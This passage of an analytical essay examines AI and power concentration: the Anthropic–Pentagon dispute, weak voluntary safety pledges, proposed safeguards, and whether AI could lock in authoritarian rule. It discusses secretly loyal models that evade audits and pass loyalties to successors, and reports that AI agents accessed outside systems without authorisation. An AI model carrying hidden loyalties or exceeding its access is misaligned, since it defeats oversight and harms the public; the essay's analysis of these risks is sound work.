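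The courts also moved much more slowly than the officials they were supposed to check. Hegseth went from his ultimatum to a formal designation in a week, while the two rulings took about six months. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in the meantime because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it didn't want to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. A six-month wait may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but a government with automated forces could do a great deal in that time.

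In October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

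Going into December, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. It can't forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Neither side has softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the limits in the court record, which cover only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

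### Who should set the limits

The government argues that voters elect a president to command the armed forces but don't elect the heads of AI companies. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael says Anthropic told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits, which would be absurd during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the limits themselves.

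People who fear concentrated power have reason to take this argument seriously, because a company that could veto a government's use of its army would itself be an actor without effective checks. If the military had five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to work out which list applied before they could act.

Anthropic's lawyer replied at the hearing in May that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared that Anthropic would draw new red lines. In its request for a rehearing, the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

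Neither side's position protects the public very well. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei points out that agencies can currently buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. A lawful programme could therefore amount to mass surveillance. Congress never voted for that result; it wrote its privacy rules before anyone could analyse so much data so cheaply. A cabinet secretary who insists on every lawful use is relying on a gap that elected lawmakers haven't yet closed.

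A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a law because it binds only that company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The military may still be able to do the same things with another company's AI. A law against bulk analysis of purchased data would cover every supplier and every agency, and voters could remove the people who passed it.

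The dispute does show that a company can keep a limit even when doing so harms it considerably, but it also gives other companies a reason not to try. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

### Promises with no law behind them

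Anthropic was less firm about another limit, its commitment to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

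If developers promise to pause only when they have a significant lead, the pause may never happen. Suppose two companies are a month apart, and each discovers that its next model is dangerous. Neither has a significant lead, so both carry on, although both might prefer that everyone stopped. If only one of them promised to pause unconditionally, the other would take the lead, so the companies would need a rule that applied to both.

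Amodei defends flexible policies on other grounds. He says that with a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the effort tends to go into things that turn out to matter very little, while the biggest risks are left out. A company can correct its policy much faster than Congress can correct a law. That is a good reason to let companies revise their rules, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to loosen them without anyone else's consent. Amodei also wants AI companies to have more internal checks than other businesses. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but the trust was already in place when Anthropic weakened its pledge.

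The largest voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted in its report on the signing that nobody can enforce it in court. A company that objected to the external audit could therefore withdraw, with some damage to its reputation as the only penalty.

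Illinois now requires independent audits under SB 315, a bill that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026. A company can't escape a legal duty by rewriting its own policy, so this requirement is stronger than the accord. But if auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules, it can still pass by weakening those rules.

Stronger laws would bring back the problem raised by the Pentagon dispute, because a government could punish critics by blocking their models. Amodei would therefore limit the blocking power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism, though he doesn't specify them.

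It would not be enough for every company to keep its word, because its AI agents could still break the limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation.

### Safeguards and how they would work

Forethought and Amodei propose safeguards that would limit what any one person could do with AI, even someone everyone trusted at first.

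One proposal is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought wants developers to write this requirement into the documents that define how a model should behave, and to have several independent groups test whether the model complies. AI systems that do research should also refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build a secret loyalty into a model.

Even a fairly accurate system would often refuse lawful orders by mistake. Suppose an army's AI receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. If it catches 90% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it will block nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. Few generals would accept that in a war. If the AI judges only the 100 orders that involve using force at home, and these include all ten unlawful orders, it will block the same nine but only about one lawful order. Narrow rules like this would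 be much easier for an army to accept, and they would cover the orders that matter most in a coup.

Auditors could also check models for hidden loyalties, but asking a model questions is unlikely to be enough. If a loyalty appears in only one in a million situations, an auditor who tries 100,000 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well. They would have to do this for each new model, because a secretly loyal AI that helps build its successor could pass the loyalty on. The company's security would also need to guard against its own senior executives, who have the best opportunity to tamper with a model.

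Giving several parties access to the best AI would keep a small group from having sole use of it. A legislature could use it to look for weaknesses in a president's emergency decree, and outside experts could use it to examine the developer's next model. Forethought also wants developers to share information about how they use their compute, so that outsiders might notice if a fifth of it went to an unexplained project. Each additional party could leak or misuse the AI, and the same concern leads companies to give their best cybersecurity models to selected defenders first. But courts, legislators and auditors are far fewer than the general public, so sharing it with them needn't arm many attackers.

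A government that buys military AI from several suppliers is better protected if one of them is disloyal. If three companies each provide a third of an army's drones, and a coup would take half, secretly loyal drones from one company would not be enough to stage it. This assumes that the companies' models don't share a flaw, which they might if one company had trained its model on another's answers. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get round one company's refusal, as Hegseth's remark to Anthropic suggests. The safeguard does little against a disloyal government, so Forethought adds a separate rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

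Amodei would allow fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies but ban them at home, including for the police. He would also give judges or a legal review panel an off switch, train the weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, or both. A ban alone is fragile because a drone built to defend a border can also be used over a city. An off switch is harder to ignore, but an enemy who hacked it could disable the whole army. Giving units separate switches, or making the switch work only inside the country, would reduce that danger.

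Finally, Amodei wants anyone who faces legal or regulatory action to have AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them. He compares this to the right to a lawyer. Suppose a tax office uses AI to go through ten years of a shopkeeper's accounts and build a case against her. She could have an equally good AI check every claim. But the tax office might run 1,000 copies while she can afford only one, so equal access would have to include compute. The right also wouldn't help people who never learn that the state is watching them.

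### Who could remove them

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What could make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The developer, by retraining it, or a government that buys only AI without such refusals | A law requiring the refusals from every supplier |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Executives who deny auditors access, or lawmakers who repeal the duty | Customers who won't use unaudited models |
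| Access for several parties | The developer, or a government that takes over its work | Copies of the model already in other hands |
| Several suppliers | Officials who award the contracts, or suppliers that merge | A legislature that controls the budget |
| Limits on autonomous weapons at home | Lawmakers by repeal, or a president who ignores the ban | An off switch outside the president's control |
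| Equal AI for citizens | Lawmakers, courts that read the right narrowly, or agencies that hide their use of AI | A basis in the constitution |

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It thinks some would survive, including government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces, because no leader could remove them alone. The Pentagon dispute casts some doubt on this, because a government that can't change a supplier's terms can exclude the supplier. Building the terms into the model wouldn't help, since the D.C. Circuit treated restrictions that a company trains into its AI as a reason to exclude the company. A company that insists its AI refuse certain uses can therefore lose its place to one that doesn't. If Congress required every supplier's AI to refuse the same uses, a president would gain nothing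 by switching suppliers.

Such a law may be easier to pass before anyone knows whom it will restrain. A president who might lose the next election has reason to limit what his successor can do with an automated army, even though the law would also limit him. Forethought hopes that this uncertainty will persuade even the most powerful leaders to support strong protections. A leader who is sure of staying in office no longer has that reason, so the protections have to be in place before AI can give anyone that confidence.

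## Whether an early advantage can become permanent

No ruler has been able to stay in power forever, because even the most secure ones die. An early advantage in AI would become permanent only if it outlasted the person who gained it and survived everything else that has ended authoritarian rule.

### How authoritarian rule has ended

A country can lose its ruler without becoming free. The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) and found that about half of all regime changes led from one autocracy to another. Often the regime survives, and someone from the same group replaces the leader. Geddes and colleagues calculate that counting every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

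Authoritarian rule can last in a country even if no individual ruler is secure. If each autocracy that fell had a 50% chance of being replaced by another, the country would go through two autocracies in a row, on average, before becoming democratic. If AI raised that chance to 90%, the average would rise to ten.

About a third of autocracies end with a coup and a quarter with an election, according to Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by the same researchers. Economic crises often hasten their fall. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that after the Cold War, when military regimes became rarer, coups removed a smaller share of autocrats and popular protest a larger one.

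In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan looks at a narrower group, totalitarian regimes, which tried to control nearly every part of life and to change how people think. The Nazis were removed only by a crushing military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that these regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He admits that there are very few cases, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one case.

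### Which of these AI could remove

Automated forces could protect a ruler from coups and revolts, if they obeyed him. He would also have less to fear from cancelling an election he expected to lose. Economic failure would be less dangerous to him because he would have fewer supporters to pay. Automated forces wouldn't desert if the money ran out, though they would stop working without electricity and spare parts.

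Succession is a harder problem, and AI could make it worse. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. A ruler who used AI to govern without a party or loyal generals would have concentrated power more than any earlier dictator, and he would leave no organisation with experience of choosing a leader.

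A ruler could put off the problem of succession by living longer. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition, and AI might speed up the research needed to do this.

Rulers could also choose their successors more carefully. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real danger comes from secret sceptics inside the party, who behave as loyally as everyone else. He was thinking of cameras that record what people do, and he worried more about brain scans and genetic tests. Amodei fears that AI could infer opinions people have never expressed. If it could, it might find the sceptics without brain scans.

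Even this kind of screening might not have stopped Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan says it is still unclear what Gorbachev fully intended when he became Soviet leader in 1985, and that his moderate reforms snowballed. If he didn't yet hold the opinions that would have disqualified him, a test could not have found them. Even if screening left each new ruler with only a 5% chance of turning out to be a reformer, the chance of at least one reformer in 20 successions would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

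Outsiders threaten a totalitarian regime in two ways. They may invade, and AI protects against that only if the regime keeps up with its rivals. They also give party officials something to compare their own system with, and Caplan thinks officials lost faith in it partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea has, but then it misses new ideas and falls behind. AI could reduce this disadvantage by doing research at home and by studying foreign science without any official having to travel, but the regime would still fall behind if its rivals had far more compute.

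### Leaving the goals to a machine

A ruler might avoid succession altogether by giving his goals to AI systems that would keep pursuing them after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make this technologically feasible. They think developers could perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of almost any goals, and could build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years.

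Human institutions change partly because new people join them and understand the rules differently. A digital system can keep exact copies of its instructions and correct errors in them. Suppose a regime has one copy of its rules, with a one in 1,000 chance each year that a random error corrupts it. After 1,000 years, the chance that the rules have changed is about 63%. Suppose instead that it keeps nine copies in different places, compares them every year and replaces any that differ from the majority. The rules then change only if at least five copies go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that happening even once in a million years is about one in eight million.

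Judges can change what a constitution means without altering a sentence of it, so preserving the text isn't enough to make the rules permanent. A regime could also preserve their interpretation by storing the AI system that first interpreted them and using it to settle disputes. The stored system would give the same answers in 500 years as it does today.

These methods protect against accidents, but not against someone who can alter all nine copies or a flaw in the software that compares them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that intelligent action or a worldwide catastrophe could still interrupt such an institution. To last, the institution would therefore also need automated police and armed forces to stop people inside the country from changing it, and no foreign rival strong enough to defeat it.

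The argument is about what would be possible, so it doesn't show that anyone is likely to do it. It also assumes that developers can make AI pursue the goals they choose.

### One world power

A single world government with no rivals would be the hardest to remove. Caplan argues that it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation would make it safer. Officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only changes that would weaken the regime.

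He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He also estimated the chance under particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
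| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan says the numbers involve guesswork, and they date from 2008, long before today's AI. They are most useful for showing how much importance he places on having several countries, since his estimate is 250 times higher if only one is left.

Caplan expected a world government to form gradually and democratically, perhaps because people feared some other catastrophe, and only later to become totalitarian. This is a warning against the kind of global governance that Bostrom thinks might be needed to stop mass destruction. Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does.

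Bostrom had also raised the possibility that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the country from keeping its monopoly long enough to do this. The short gap between frontier and open-weight models supports him, but a rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it. His reply is also weaker if a runaway lead in AI is possible.

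### Several repressive blocs

Amodei compares a stalemate between repressive powers to the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan thinks such a world would also be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarianism, because officials who travelled abroad would see only more poverty and fear, and foreign enemies would help each government keep its supporters loyal.

A world split into three authoritarian blocs would be less stable than a single authoritarian world government, because any of the blocs could change. If each government has a 0.1% chance of liberalising in a given year, a single world government has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years without liberalising, but the chance that all three blocs last that long is only about 5%. One free country wouldn't liberate the others, but its success could make them look bad to their own officials, which is why Caplan thinks more countries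 would mean less danger.

The blocs would also have to keep pace with each other. In Orwell's novel, science has almost stopped, so this is easy. Powerful AI could make it much harder, since a bloc that neglected research for a few years might lose a war. Three governments that wanted to stay in power might agree to slow down together, but each would have to trust its two enemies not to cheat.

### A lasting order of accountable states

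The same technology could help protect a world in which power stays divided. Countries could agree that nobody may control most of the world's compute, and they could train their military AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Inspectors could use AI to check that everyone complied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before AI starts to improve very quickly. Afterwards there might be too little time, or one side might already be strong enough to refuse. To illustrate the lack of time, the paper imagines the last century's events happening ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

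A democracy would be harder to make permanent than a dictatorship, because it has to leave people free to oppose it. A dictator can arrest everyone who wants a different system, but a democracy that did so would no longer be accountable.

Locking in too much would also be a mistake. In 1800 the United States had elections and courts, but it also had slavery, and almost no women could vote. If AI had enforced the laws of that time for ever, later generations couldn't have corrected them. People today are probably making mistakes that their descendants will want to correct too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings among the questions that societies have yet to settle, and a permanent answer chosen in a hurry could be terrible. Caplan adds that countries learn which policies work by trying different ones, which they couldn't do if one set of laws applied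 everywhere.

A safer approach would be to protect only the rules that divide power and allow people to replace their leaders. Germany's constitution does something similar by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy. But even these rules may need changing, and an easier amendment process would also make them easier to abolish. If 30 countries shared control of the system and 20 had to agree to any change, an aspiring world ruler would have to win over 20 governments. Requiring all 30 to agree would make this harder, but it would also let a single government keep a bad rule in place indefinitely.

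### What could still break a lock-in

Some objections to the idea that AI could make a regime permanent assume that the AI is unreliable. For example, its goals might drift over many generations of models until it no longer did what the regime's founders wanted. This objection would fail if the AI reliably pursued the goals its developers gave it, even in situations they never imagined.

Nobody yet knows how to build such AI. Amodei describes training a model as closer to "growing" something than to building it, and warns that tests may not reveal bad behaviour because models can act differently in different circumstances. A regime that depended on AI for 1,000 years would face many untested circumstances. But if the AI stopped serving the dictator, people might still not be free, because its goals could be just as bad for them.

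New technology could also threaten a regime. Some of Orwell's critics argue that photocopiers and fax machines undermined communist governments by helping people learn about the outside world and organise. A world government with reliable AI could mostly avoid this threat by banning research it didn't control and making most discoveries before its opponents did. The threat is much greater in a world of several blocs. A bloc that banned research would fall behind the others, so each bloc would have to keep replacing its AI with better versions, and each replacement would give someone a chance to tamper with the AI.

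Reliable AI can't remove competition between the blocs either, because a ruler with a perfectly obedient army can still lose a war to another. But competition threatens particular rulers more than it threatens repression. If one dictator conquers another, the people of the defeated country may just get a new dictator, and the world is closer to having a single ruler.

The people in charge would also still have disputes, because an AI system's perfect obedience doesn't settle whose orders it should obey. Suppose nine people control it by majority vote. Five of them could expel the other four, and then three of the five could expel the remaining two. Anyone who foresaw this would have reason to oppose the first expulsion, but if nobody did, fewer people would end up in power. The nine could prevent these expulsions by agreeing on fixed rules at the start and having the AI enforce them. Disputes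 therefore do the most good before anyone has secured control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that most of today's powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration, since they could lose out to their rivals. It also says that concentrated power is likely to reinforce itself, because those who have it can use their AI to keep it.

Finally, a ruler may change his mind. Reliable AI doesn't prevent this, and if it obeys him, it would help him free his prisoners as efficiently as it had helped him arrest them. The same is true of every successor who inherits control. So even extremely strong rule by people with obedient AI could end because of one person's decision.

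To rule that out, he would have to order the AI to pursue his present goals and ignore any later instructions, including his own. He might want this protection against a successor like Gorbachev, or against someone who forced him to give new orders. But he would give up control of the AI, and he couldn't correct his goals if he had described them badly. A ruler who trusted nobody else with power might be just as reluctant to trust a machine that no longer took his orders. He could wait until he was close to death, when he had little control left to lose, but he would then be relying on a system that had never governed without him.
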